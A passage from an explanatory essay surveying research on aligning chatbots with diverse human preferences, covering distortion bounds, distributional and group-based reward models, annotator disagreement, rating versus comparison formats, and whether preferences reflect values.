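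*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses this kind of model to calculate how much benefit users might lose on average. It defines a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means users may get only half the benefit they could have had.

Benefits in their model run from 0 to 1, and a number β describes how reliably people choose what benefits them more. At β = 4, someone who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 98% of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

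(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The limit is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.07 at β = 4 and 5.00 at β = 10, even with unlimited data. It rises with β because people who choose more reliably reveal less about how strongly they feel.

This example, built the same way as their proof, shows how the loss arises at β = 4. A chatbot can choose between one plain reply and many sarcastic ones. For 17% of users, the plain reply is worth 1 and each sarcastic reply is worth 0. For the other 83%, each sarcastic reply is worth 0.1 and the plain one is worth 0. The minority almost always chooses the plain reply over a sarcastic one, while the majority leans only slightly the other way, so choices split about evenly for every pair of replies. The comparisons therefore provide no basis for favouring the plain reply, although its average benefit is 0.17 and a sarcastic reply's is only 0.083.

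*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the lowest possible distortion in this model. It looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons, instead of giving each reply a score. In the example with A, B and C, it always chooses A, which wins a majority against each of the others.

Standard reward-model training has a higher worst-case distortion, roughly β or more when β is large. Developers usually limit how much training may change a chatbot's original behaviour. Under such a limit, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β, while that of Nash learning stays the same. The scores fit frequently compared replies best. If the original chatbot hardly ever gives those replies, training mostly chooses between others whose relative scores may be badly wrong.

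These worst cases mean that a developer can't assume that fitting the comparisons well will satisfy people on average, though they don't measure how much users of a particular chatbot lose.

### Learning a range of scores

One remedy is to have the reward model produce a range of likely scores for each reply instead of one number. In one version of *distributional preference learning*, by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model gives each reply a mean μ and a standard deviation s. If an annotator chooses reply a over reply b, the loss is:

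−ln Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A reply whose results are hard to predict from its mean gets a large s. A developer can have people inspect such replies, or can judge each reply by the low end of its range. The second option penalises a joke that some people love and others hate.

The researchers tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harm comparisons. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data using the opposite question, so that the reward model couldn't guess the question from the prompt. They then calculated the share of variation in scores that came from differences between the replies' means rather than from the spread around each mean. It was 0.89 for helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for harm data alone, but 0.53 for the mixture. The method had therefore detected that information was missing, although the researchers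 had not specified what it was.

Judging replies by the low end of their range of scores also made the reward model more cautious. The researchers collected 187 pairs of replies to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply higher in 25.1% of pairs, compared with 13.4% for a version that learned a range of scores and used the bottom 1%. On ordinary prompts, this version picked the more helpful reply 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

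This method requires no information about the annotators, not even which answers came from the same person, so it can't show whether a wide range comes from two groups with firm, opposing views or from individuals who are unsure. The theorem about averages also applies to this method, because it learns from the same comparisons.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) extends this idea with a model that learns a probability for each step of a rating scale. The resulting distribution can have two peaks, which could represent a split among annotators. Developers can also label some replies as good, normal or bad to give the scores an absolute meaning. But the main benchmarks measure how often the model picks the better reply, not whether two peaks correspond to two real groups.

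### Protecting the worst-off group

Instead of merging everyone's preferences, a developer can learn a separate reward model for each group and train the chatbot to help whichever group it currently serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, developed this approach after showing that a single reward model can fail a minority. In their test, GPT-4 played the part of annotators from two groups with different preferences. The table shows how accurately a single reward model predicted each group's choices:

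| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

With twice as many people in one group as in the other, predictions for the minority were already slightly worse than a coin toss.

To find the groups, MaxMin-RLHF assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their answers, retrains each model on the answers of its assigned annotators, and repeats. This requires a record of which answers came from the same person, enough answers from each person to show a pattern, and the number of groups to look for, but not the annotators' age, gender or nationality. The method sorted all the simulated annotators correctly by the fourth round, but real people may not divide so clearly into two groups.

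In the joke example, the 40 people who are hurt are the worst-off group, so the chatbot would leave the joke out. It would do the same if only one person in 100 were hurt, because the rule doesn't depend on the size of each group.

Identifying the worst-off group also requires comparing scores from different reward models. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so the developer needs a way to put the groups on a common scale. Ratings pose the same problem, since it is hard to tell whether one person's 5 equals another's.

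Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, compare each group's average benefit with the most it could get from a single mix of replies chosen for that group, within the same limit on changing the chatbot. This avoids comparing one group's benefit with another's. Their method extends the best possible distortion guarantee to every group at once and lets a chatbot treat users differently depending on their groups. It needs only one comparison per person, but the developer must name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them, during training and when people use the chatbot.

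They tested the method with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings both to simulate comparisons and to measure how satisfied people would be. The method's average distortion for the worst-served of six overlapping groups was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.12 for choosing a coffee at random. Nash learning, which is designed to satisfy the population as a whole, therefore did worse for that group than random choice.

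Serving groups differently works for a chatbot's private replies but is less useful to a platform that must decide whether to show a comment to everyone.

### Choosing a voting rule

Developers could also choose the voting rule openly. They would train a model to predict, for any two replies, what share of people prefer each. They could then apply a rule to those shares, and change the rule later without collecting new data. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this works for Borda count and the Copeland rule, among others. The Copeland rule scores a reply by the number of other replies it beats in a majority vote, minus the number it loses to. In the example, A beats two replies and loses to none, so it comes first.

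Other rules need each person's full ranking. Suppose one person ranks three replies B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B. Every pair is tied. If they instead rank them A, B, C and C, B, A, every pair is still tied, but A now has a first-place vote and B has none. A rule that counts first choices would treat the two cases differently, even though the pairwise shares are the same in both.

Rules based on pairwise shares don't require names or repeated answers from the same person, but they need comparisons from a representative sample of the people whose views should count. Somebody has to decide who those people are. If the people hurt by the joke make up 40% of a platform's users but 10% of its annotators, all of these rules will understate their opposition. Even with a perfect sample, a rule that follows the majority would still choose the joke, because the shares don't show that it hurts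 some people far more than it pleases others.

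## How do the format and the treatment of disagreement change a trained model?

Theory shows that merging people's answers can hide a minority's views, but not how much this changes a real chatbot. Researchers can measure the effect by preparing several versions of the same answers, training a copy of the same model on each, and comparing the results.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, used ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five replies that a chatbot without safety training had written to prompts about gender. They rated how far they agreed that each reply was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive and open, stereotyped, and helpful, on a 5-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". About three people rated each of the 1,761 replies, and their ratings differed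 in roughly 85% of cases.

The researchers then trained seven small open models with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' replies for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows how far the average score fell below that of the untrained models:

| Choice tested | Version of the ratings | Fall in toxicity |
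|---|---|---|
| Scale | 5 points | 0.242 |
| | 3 points | 0.225 |
| | 2 points | 0.198 |
| Disagreement | All ratings kept | 0.242 |
| | Average rating | 0.229 |
| | Majority vote | 0.158 |
| | One rating picked at random | 0.146 |
| | Only replies with full consensus | 0.039 |

The 5-point scale lowered toxicity 22% more than the 2-point scale, and keeping all the ratings lowered it 53% more than taking the majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that finer scales help and that disagreement contains information developers should keep. Both conclusions are plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence for them than it appears from these percentages.

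### More information or just more data?

The researchers derived the 3-point and 2-point ratings from annotators' 5-point answers. They merged "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree", and for the 2-point version they also dropped every neutral answer. The results therefore show what a developer loses by simplifying 5-point ratings after collecting them, but not what would happen if annotators answered a yes-or-no question. Annotators with only two options would have to assign their neutral cases to one of them, and might use the two labels differently from the start.

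Simplifying the ratings also leaves fewer pairs to train on, because the training method needs one reply in each pair to be rated better than the other. If two replies have toxicity ratings of 4 and 5 on the 5-point scale, they can be put in order, but on the 3-point scale both become "agree" and the pair can't be used. The method ignores how far apart the ratings are, so a finer scale can help only by changing which pairs are available and which reply in each pair counts as better.

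The evidence for using a five-point scale over a three-point one is also unclear. Ali and colleagues call that difference marginal, but report almost the same p-value for it (0.0140) as for the much larger difference between the five-point and two-point scales (0.0141). One of these values may be a misprint.

The test of disagreement has a bigger problem, because the datasets differed in size. The version that kept every toxicity rating had 5,475 of them, while using an average, a majority vote or a random pick left one label for each of the 1,761 replies. The full-consensus version had only about 260 replies, because raters agreed completely on roughly 15% of the total, so it is unsurprising that a model learned little from it.

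The random picks help separate the effect of the number of ratings from the effect of disagreement. Picking one rating at random doesn't favour the majority, so minority views should appear in about the right proportion. But this version did slightly worse than majority vote and much worse than the full data, probably mainly because it had less than a third as many ratings as the full data.

The result for averages supports the same conclusion. Averaging also hides minority views, but training on averages worked nearly as well as training on the full data, even though it used only as many labels as majority vote. Averaging three ratings reduces the effect of one careless or unusual answer. A majority vote among three people with five options often can't do this, because there is no majority if all three choose different ratings, and the researchers broke such ties at random. Majority vote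 was therefore partly a random pick, and the results for the two methods, 0.158 and 0.146, are close.

The experiment gives a good reason not to reduce a few 5-point ratings to the most common one, but much weaker evidence that the views of minorities made the models less toxic.

### What the toxicity score can't show

Two human experts checked 50 replies and agreed with GPT-4o-mini's judgements of toxicity and emotional awareness 85% of the time on average. That is reasonable for detecting large changes, but a difference as small as 0.242 against 0.225 depends heavily on how that one model scores toxicity. A low toxicity score also doesn't mean that a chatbot gives the replies its raters wanted, because a chatbot that politely refused every request would score very low too.

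This matters most when the raters belong to different groups. The researchers trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

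But Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a reply a higher rating for emotional awareness. They may have had a different idea of emotional awareness, which the models trained on their ratings learned but GPT-4o-mini didn't apply. To test this, the researchers would need to show each model's replies to people from the group whose ratings it was trained on.

The training method made a larger difference than the scale. In one test, the researchers trained models for low toxicity and emotional awareness together. Direct preference optimization lowered toxicity by 0.159, whereas Group Relative Policy Optimization, which turned the five possible answers into rewards between 0 and 1, lowered it by 0.020. A finding about formats may therefore not carry over to another training method, but the two methods differ in too many ways for this result to show that order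 is more useful than numbers.

Ali and colleagues built their training pairs from ratings rather than having people compare replies directly, so their study doesn't show whether asking "which reply is more toxic?" would have produced a better model.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same replies

Earlier studies had collected both formats for the same replies, though they asked about general quality rather than offensiveness. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate replies from 1 to 7, and separately had people choose the better of two replies or call them equal. The researchers then checked whether the reply with the higher rating was also the one people chose. Across 500 pairs, the two formats gave the same result only 40.6% of the time:

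| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% |
| Equal ratings, but one reply chosen | 27.5% |
| Different ratings, but "equal" when compared | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues describe ratings and pairwise comparisons as contradicting each other in about 60% of cases, but most of these mismatches involve a tie in one format. For example, two replies can both deserve a 5 even though one is slightly better. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same reply about two thirds of the time.

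Ordinary disagreement between people accounts for some of the rest. One annotator's choices matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half a point for cases where just one side said "equal". The format also seems to have changed what people paid attention to. In one example, annotators comparing two replies preferred the more detailed one and found the other dull, but annotators rating them separately marked the detailed reply down for being dense and not following the instructions.

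The researchers next trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both produced by GPT-3.5-Turbo because human answers were too expensive to collect at that scale. A chatbot wrote 64 replies to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model picked its favourite. Human judges then evaluated the picks against replies from an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the chatbot's win rate:

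| How people judged the result | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Ratings | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that evaluation favours the format used in training. The first row fits this well, but in the second the advantage for ratings is only 0.7 points, too small to mean much with 553 prompts. A safer conclusion is that only comparisons showed a clear difference between the two reward models. Either way, a developer who both trains and tests with comparisons alone may overestimate the benefit.

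Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) made a closer comparison using human data in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators rated each of two replies to the same prompt from 1 to 5, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't call the replies equal, but they could reject both as invalid.

The two formats matched much better here. The difference between the replies' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference. The same people gave both answers in one sitting, which may have encouraged them to be consistent, and the researchers combined several people's answers. Comparisons still added some information, since 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings had an overall preference for one reply.

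Wang and colleagues also used the strength of each preference. They multiplied the usual Bradley-Terry loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so a strong preference counts three times as much as a slight one. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of replies with known right answers:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5% |
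| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

Ratings and weighted comparisons differed by only 0.3 percentage points, or about nine pairs if every pair counts equally. Asking how much better one reply was than the other made a bigger difference than the choice between ratings and comparisons. Using both formats gave the best result, though only 0.7 points above ratings alone.

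These figures provide little evidence about contested judgements, because the researchers removed many such judgements before training. They discarded 10% of the tasks because annotators' preferences were too far apart, and another 22% because the average preference was close to zero. Discarding these tasks and ignoring outlying answers raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.878, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more. This filtering may be sensible when the aim is to recognise a correct answer to a maths question, but with offensive jokes it could remove the cases a developer needs to understand.

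### Using comparisons and ratings together

Comparisons give an order without a cut-off, and ratings give a cut-off but often can't separate items at the top of the scale. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, combine them by treating each rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. For offensiveness, this would be a comment exactly on the boundary. If the answers are simply yes or no, the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the chance that an annotator calls comment i offensive is:

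P(i is offensive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − t)))

Here s_i is the same score that the comparisons use, and t is the score of the imaginary comment. Suppose comparisons show that comment B scores 1.1 above comment A, and half of people call B offensive. Then t equals B's score, and the formula predicts that 25% of people will call A offensive. If the real figure is close to 25%, the two kinds of answer are consistent. The method estimates the scores and the boundary together, so a developer doesn't need to add a cut-off afterwards.

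However, the method uses one t for all annotators, so if Ana and Ben have different thresholds, it places the boundary somewhere between them, as a single fixed label would. A developer could give each annotator a separate t, but would need enough ratings from each person to estimate it.

Fageot and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated items. When ratings and comparisons cost the same and errors on all items mattered equally, spending the budget on ratings, comparisons or both gave similar results, though comparisons did slightly better.

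A mixture of ratings and comparisons did better when errors on the highest-scoring items counted most, a few items had far higher scores than the rest, and a comparison cost three or eight times as much as a rating. The simulated developer first collected ratings to find the likely top items, then spent most of the remaining budget comparing those. In the most favourable case, which also used information about which items belonged together, a weighted correlation with the true scores rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with both. Any split that gave each format at least 10% of the budget worked about equally well.

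That case had a budget of 100,000 for 100 items, enough for 1,000 ratings per item. Few projects could collect that many, but mixtures also did better with much smaller budgets. The method would suit a platform that wants to deal with its worst comments first. Moderators more often need accuracy near the boundary between removing a comment and keeping it. Comparing the comments closest to t might help in the same way, but the simulations didn't test this.

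### Training on everyone's answers

If a developer has kept each annotator's answer, the simplest way to use them is to train a classifier on the *label distribution*, the share of annotators who chose each label. For a yes-or-no question, the usual loss is:

loss = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

Here p is the share of people who called the comment offensive, and q is the classifier's predicted probability that it is offensive. Ana called the "genius" comment offensive, and Ben and Chloe didn't, so p is 1/3 and the loss is lowest when q is also 1/3. Majority vote would set p to 0 and so push q towards 0 in training.

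Training on the three answers one at a time has the same effect. Ana's answer contributes −ln q, the other two each contribute −ln(1 − q), and the average of the three is the same formula. The two approaches differ only if comments have different numbers of annotators, because a comment with ten separate answers then counts more than one with three.

A training set can include contested comments yet discard the disagreement about them by giving each comment only its majority label. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) compared two classifiers trained on majority labels, using tweets from *Agreeing to Disagree* that had each been labelled by five people. One classifier was trained on 1,800 tweets with at most one dissenting annotator, and the other on those tweets plus 900 that had split three to two. Adding the contested tweets changed the F1 score by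 about one point or less in each category of disputed test tweets. The score rose for ambiguous tweets and fell for those that lacked context.

One reason may be that a majority label on a 3–2 split is nearly arbitrary, so the classifier learns little from it. Another is that Sandri and colleagues also scored the test against majority labels. A classifier that correctly predicts that 40% of people will be offended gets no credit when the only accepted answer is "not offensive". Testing a model against everyone's answers is as important as training it on them.

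Leaving contested tweets out of the training data also has risks. A classifier trained only on tweets with high agreement was tested on disputed tweets containing swear words. Its F1 score was 89 on those the majority found offensive and 40 on those the majority found inoffensive. It had apparently learned to treat swearing as a sign of offence, which works on clear cases but fails on friendly or casual swearing.

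### One output per annotator

A label distribution can show that one in three annotators objected to each comment, but not that Ana objected every time. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) kept that information in *Dealing with Disagreements* by giving a classifier a separate output for each annotator. All the outputs share the part of the model that reads the text, so every label helps train that part. Each output learns to predict one annotator's labels from the comments that person labelled. If the classifier predicts that Ana will object to a comment and that Ben and Chloe won't, the developer can take a majority vote of the predictions, report the split, or use Ana's alone.

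Training a separate output for each annotator requires many answers from each person. In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, each participant rated just five replies, so each output would have only five training examples. An output trained on one annotator's answers, such as Ana's, also gives no information about a user who took no part in the annotation.

*Jury Learning*, by Gordon and colleagues (2022), requires the developer to specify which kinds of people should sit on an imaginary jury and in what proportions. A model predicts how each juror would label a comment, and the verdict combines those predictions.

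Suppose members of Group 1 have a 27% chance of calling a comment offensive, and members of Group 2 have a 73% chance. A jury with eight members of Group 1 and four of Group 2 would average 5.1 votes out of 12 for "offensive". A jury with four members of Group 1 and eight of Group 2 would average 6.9. The first jury would usually keep the comment and the second would usually remove it, even though the predictions for each group's members are the same.

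In an ordinary dataset, whoever happened to do the annotation is in effect the jury. Jury learning requires the developer to choose a jury openly and lets them change it without collecting new labels. For example, a platform might give more seats to the people a comment targets. But the method doesn't determine which jury is fair, and the verdict is only as reliable as the model's predictions of how people who didn't rate the comment would vote.

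### Does it help to know who is answering?

Those guesses often rely on age, gender, ethnicity or nationality. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (October 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested how much such information helps language models predict who will find a text offensive. The three datasets they used, including D3CODE, averaged about 9, 33 and 81 annotators per text.

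The models came in three versions. One received only the text, another also received the annotator's demographic profile, and a third also had to reason about how someone with that profile might react. Before each final answer, the models estimated what share of the general population would be offended. The versions with a profile also predicted whether the annotator was more, less or equally likely to be offended.

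The profiles made almost no difference for individual annotators. Models without special training had a balanced accuracy of 58.7% with the text alone, 58.9% with a profile and 58.8% with reasoning, compared with 50% for guessing. Trained models' accuracy fell from 58.3% with the text alone to 56.5% with reasoning.

The benefit was clearer when the researchers averaged the predictions for a group or for everyone who judged a text. They explain this by dividing each person's answer into three parts:

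answer = population average + effect of the person's demographic profile + individual difference

A profile can help only with the first two parts. Individual differences tend to cancel out in an average, so errors in the other parts become easier to see. If individual differences have variance σ², they contribute σ²/n to the error in an average over n people.

Suppose σ² is 0.20, and a profile reduces the rest of the squared error from 0.03 to 0.01. For one person, the total falls from 0.23 to 0.21, which would be hard to notice. For an average over 20 people, σ²/n is 0.01, so the total halves from 0.04 to 0.02, although the profile is equally informative in both cases.

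The data fit this explanation. No single demographic characteristic accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation in people's labels for the same text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

But some of the improvement probably comes from profiles making the model's answers vary, and has little to do with understanding groups. A model given only the text tends to give the same yes or no for every annotator, so the share of yes answers is close to 0% or 100% even when people are divided. Almost any sensible variation would bring it closer to the true share.

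The models' direct estimates of the population's view support this suspicion. Without profiles, the untrained models' estimates had an average squared error of 0.065. Averaging their yes-or-no predictions gave an error of 0.191 without profiles and 0.128 with profiles and reasoning. A developer who wants to know how many people a comment will offend is therefore better off asking the model for that number directly.

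Profiles also improved the direct estimates, from 0.065 to about 0.050, even though a population's view shouldn't depend on which annotator's profile the model is given. Wang and colleagues found that models without profiles predicted too much agreement. For 37.1% of the texts, these models predicted that fewer than 10% of people would be offended, but this was true of only 16.8%. With profiles, the predicted share fell to about 26%. Showing the models that annotators differ seems to have made the predictions more cautious.

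The models learned something about particular groups, mainly when they had to reason about the profile. In one example, a model predicted that most people would accept a text, but correctly predicted that a Japanese annotator would object because of the topic's history. Correct predictions of this kind were rare. When models had to identify which texts a group would judge unusually harshly or leniently, even the best version scored less than 4 percentage points above chance. That is a weak basis for assigning opinions to an individual user, and the researchers warn that doing so could reproduce stereotypes.

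### Comparing people as well as texts

Another recent method uses comparisons to predict individual answers. In September 2026, Shi and colleagues built a scale on which each item is a *case-person pair*, such as "this request, as judged by this person". A comparison can be about which of two requests the same person would find more harmful, or which of two people would find the same request more harmful.

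A panel of five language models made all the comparisons, reading the requests and the people's profiles and voting on each pair. The researchers turned the votes into Elo ratings and used them to train a smaller model called SubJudge. Comparisons give no natural end points, so they rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 9 and first trained SubJudge to predict the nearest whole number. They then trained it with a Bradley-Terry loss to put the pairs in the right order.

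The researchers tested SubJudge on the harm ratings in PluriHarms. The table shows the average difference between predicted and actual individual ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Whole numbers only | 0.196 |
| Order only | 0.179 |
| Whole numbers, then order | 0.166 |
| People's actual ratings instead of machine comparisons | 0.164 |

Training on order clearly helped, probably because rounding to ten whole numbers had removed small differences that the comparisons could restore. The final error was slightly below the 0.168 of Kimi K3, the best large model in the test. But training on people's own ratings worked just as well, since the difference between 0.166 and 0.164 is well within the margin of error. Machine comparisons were therefore a good substitute for human ratings here.

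An error of 0.166 is still nearly 17 points on the original scale from 0 to 100. It also doesn't measure how well the judges compared two people considering the same request, which is harder. The judges had only the profiles to base that comparison on, and personal traits explained very little of the variation in PluriHarms. Asking the people themselves wouldn't solve this, because Ana can say which of two comments offends her more, but she can't know whether a comment offends her more than it offends Chloe.

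## What does a preference reveal about a person's values?

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a poem and asks whether it is any good. Ana compares two replies, "It's clumsy, and the last verse is embarrassing" and "It's lovely, don't change a word," and picks the first. A developer might conclude that she values honesty, or at least that she puts it above kindness. But she may have chosen that reply because it mentioned a particular verse, or because she disliked the poem and wanted the chatbot to agree with her.

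A preference, as AI developers use the word, is an ordering of two options. A value is a standard that someone applies when judging them, such as honesty, kindness or fairness. Researchers often treat the two as the same thing. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 about aligning AI with human values. They judged that 79% never say what values are and that 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them. These figures are rough because the readers often disagreed about how to classify a paper. The papers were also more likely to focus on preferences because the team found them by following citations of four well-known works on learning from human preferences.

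### The case for learning from choices

People can choose between replies without being able to define a value. Ana may not be able to say how much rudeness is acceptable in honest criticism, but she can recognise a reply that goes too far. A rule she wrote in advance might not cover criticism of a child's poem or a poem for a funeral. When she compares two actual replies, she can consider details that nobody thought to put in a rule.

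Choices are also cheap to collect, and a developer who collects them doesn't have to impose a definition of honesty. The philosopher Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that preferences will probably remain important because data on people's choices are plentiful and the alternatives tend to rely more on experts, which makes them less democratic.

Asking people about their values in general may not work any better. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Re³Culture, a new dataset from over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in a standard values questionnaire and also ranked the values that mattered to them in specific situations, such as a family disagreement. The questionnaire answers correctly predicted which of two values a person would rank higher in a situation about 53%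 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

One reason is that people's priorities change with the topic. Participants gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity in questions about personal life choices, but gave conformity more weight in questions about law and social justice. A language model also translated people's answers into the questionnaire's categories, which may have hidden part of the connection. But a choice between two real replies at least shows what somebody does in a concrete case.

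Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against treating preferences as the goal of training in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, but they think learning from preferences can work well for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip. People usually know how to weigh cost against quality in these tasks, but it is less clear that they know how to weigh honesty against offence.

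### People choose for mixed reasons

PRISM is a dataset of conversations between language models and people from many countries, who scored the replies and explained their preferences in their own words. Yao and colleagues took the conversations about values or controversial topics, where values should matter most, and had a language model sort the explanations. One explanation could give several reasons:

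| Reason | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55.7% |
| Factual accuracy | 29.5% |
| Fluency | 17.4% |
| Diversity | 11.7% |
| Agreement with the person's values | 11.4% |

The researchers also estimated how much the chosen and rejected replies differed in the values they expressed, and divided the pairs into four groups by the size of that difference. If people were choosing by values, they should have mentioned values more often when the difference was larger. The share who mentioned values was 5.7% in the group with the smallest differences, then 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4% as the differences grew.

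The 11.4% probably underestimates how often values affected the choice. People who agree with a reply may simply call it helpful or accurate, and Ana might well say that the blunt reply was "more useful". But most people who gave helpfulness as a reason presumably meant it, so a developer who assumes that people always choose a reply for its values will often be wrong.

People can also give the same answer because of different values. Two participants in Re³Culture, one from Singapore and one from China, both thought that media companies should be responsible for spreading misinformation. The first cared mainly about accuracy, and the second about public safety and social order. They might disagree about a true report that could cause a panic, but nobody could predict this from their shared answer.

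A study of medical advice gives a more direct comparison of preferences and values, because the same people chose between answers and rated them. In Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, clinicians saw pairs of AI answers without knowing which models had written them. They chose the better answer and rated both from −2 to 2 on several criteria. The table shows how the preferred answer's rating compared with the other's in about 5,200 choices, or 3,800 for the last two rows:

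| Criterion | Lower | Equal | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% |

In 39% to 46% of choices, depending on the criterion, the clinician preferred an answer they had rated no higher than the other. In 19.8% of choices, the preferred answer had no advantage on any criterion. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

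The table supports a milder conclusion, because most of these cases are ties, and it makes sense to choose the clearer of two equally safe answers. When the harmlessness ratings differed, clinicians preferred the answer they rated safer in 54 of 58 cases (93%). Some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choice, but they clearly didn't ignore safety.

A developer who sees only which answer was chosen can't tell whether safety affected the choice. They also can't tell whether the chosen answer was safe, because someone comparing two dangerous answers still has to choose one. For the model that clinicians preferred most, 18.0% of the harmlessness ratings were −1 or −2, which meant that the answer was misleading, unsafe or otherwise unacceptable.

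Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the choices from features of the answers. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from length, clarity and completeness scored 0.588, slightly more than the 0.551 for accuracy and harmlessness. Predictions from all the features together scored 0.731, much less than the sum of the two scores, so the two groups of features overlap heavily. The researchers call length, clarity and completeness "surface" features, but completeness can matter for safety, since an incomplete answer may leave out a warning.

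### Some answers don't come from a settled view

All of this assumes that people had a preference before anyone asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question that assumption. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way of training a chatbot on people's judgements. Drawing on research into surveys and decision-making, they divide annotators' answers into four kinds:

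- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no view but has to say something. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people answered the same political question almost at random when asked again months later.
- People form a *constructed preference* on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind. Ana may think about honesty today and the poet's feelings tomorrow.
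- A *measurement artifact* comes from a problem with the task, such as an annotator misreading it.
- A *genuine preference* stays much the same when the question is repeated or worded differently.

Each category calls for a different response. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, and fix the tasks that produce artifacts. They would train on genuine preferences, including those that conflict with other people's.

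To find unstable answers, they first looked in PRISM for people who had scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. In 44 cases, the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then 54. That reply could seem either balanced or evasive.

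The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but not fully formed preference. The cases include only answers that had already changed, so we can't conclude from them that most ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes. The distinction between non-attitudes and constructed preferences also depends on the researchers' judgement of whether a reply gives people anything to have a view about.

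Their second test was about wording. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so the researchers used software to find requests with similar meanings, and considered three pairs equivalent. When the same person rated both requests in one of these pairs, the ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time.

In the most extreme example, one person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two similar requests about interfering with a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The first asked how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", and the second how to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing automatic shutdown. Someone who knows little about reactors might take the second for a question about efficiency. The difference in ratings would then reflect a misunderstanding of the text rather than a change in how much the person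 cares about nuclear accidents.

A small additional survey was a cleaner test, because the researchers made minor changes to the wording themselves. About 13% of annotators gave inconsistent scores. All these results come from ratings, and a 100-point scale gives people more room to vary than a choice between two replies. But the experts on Chinese painting also sometimes changed their choice when they saw the same pair again.

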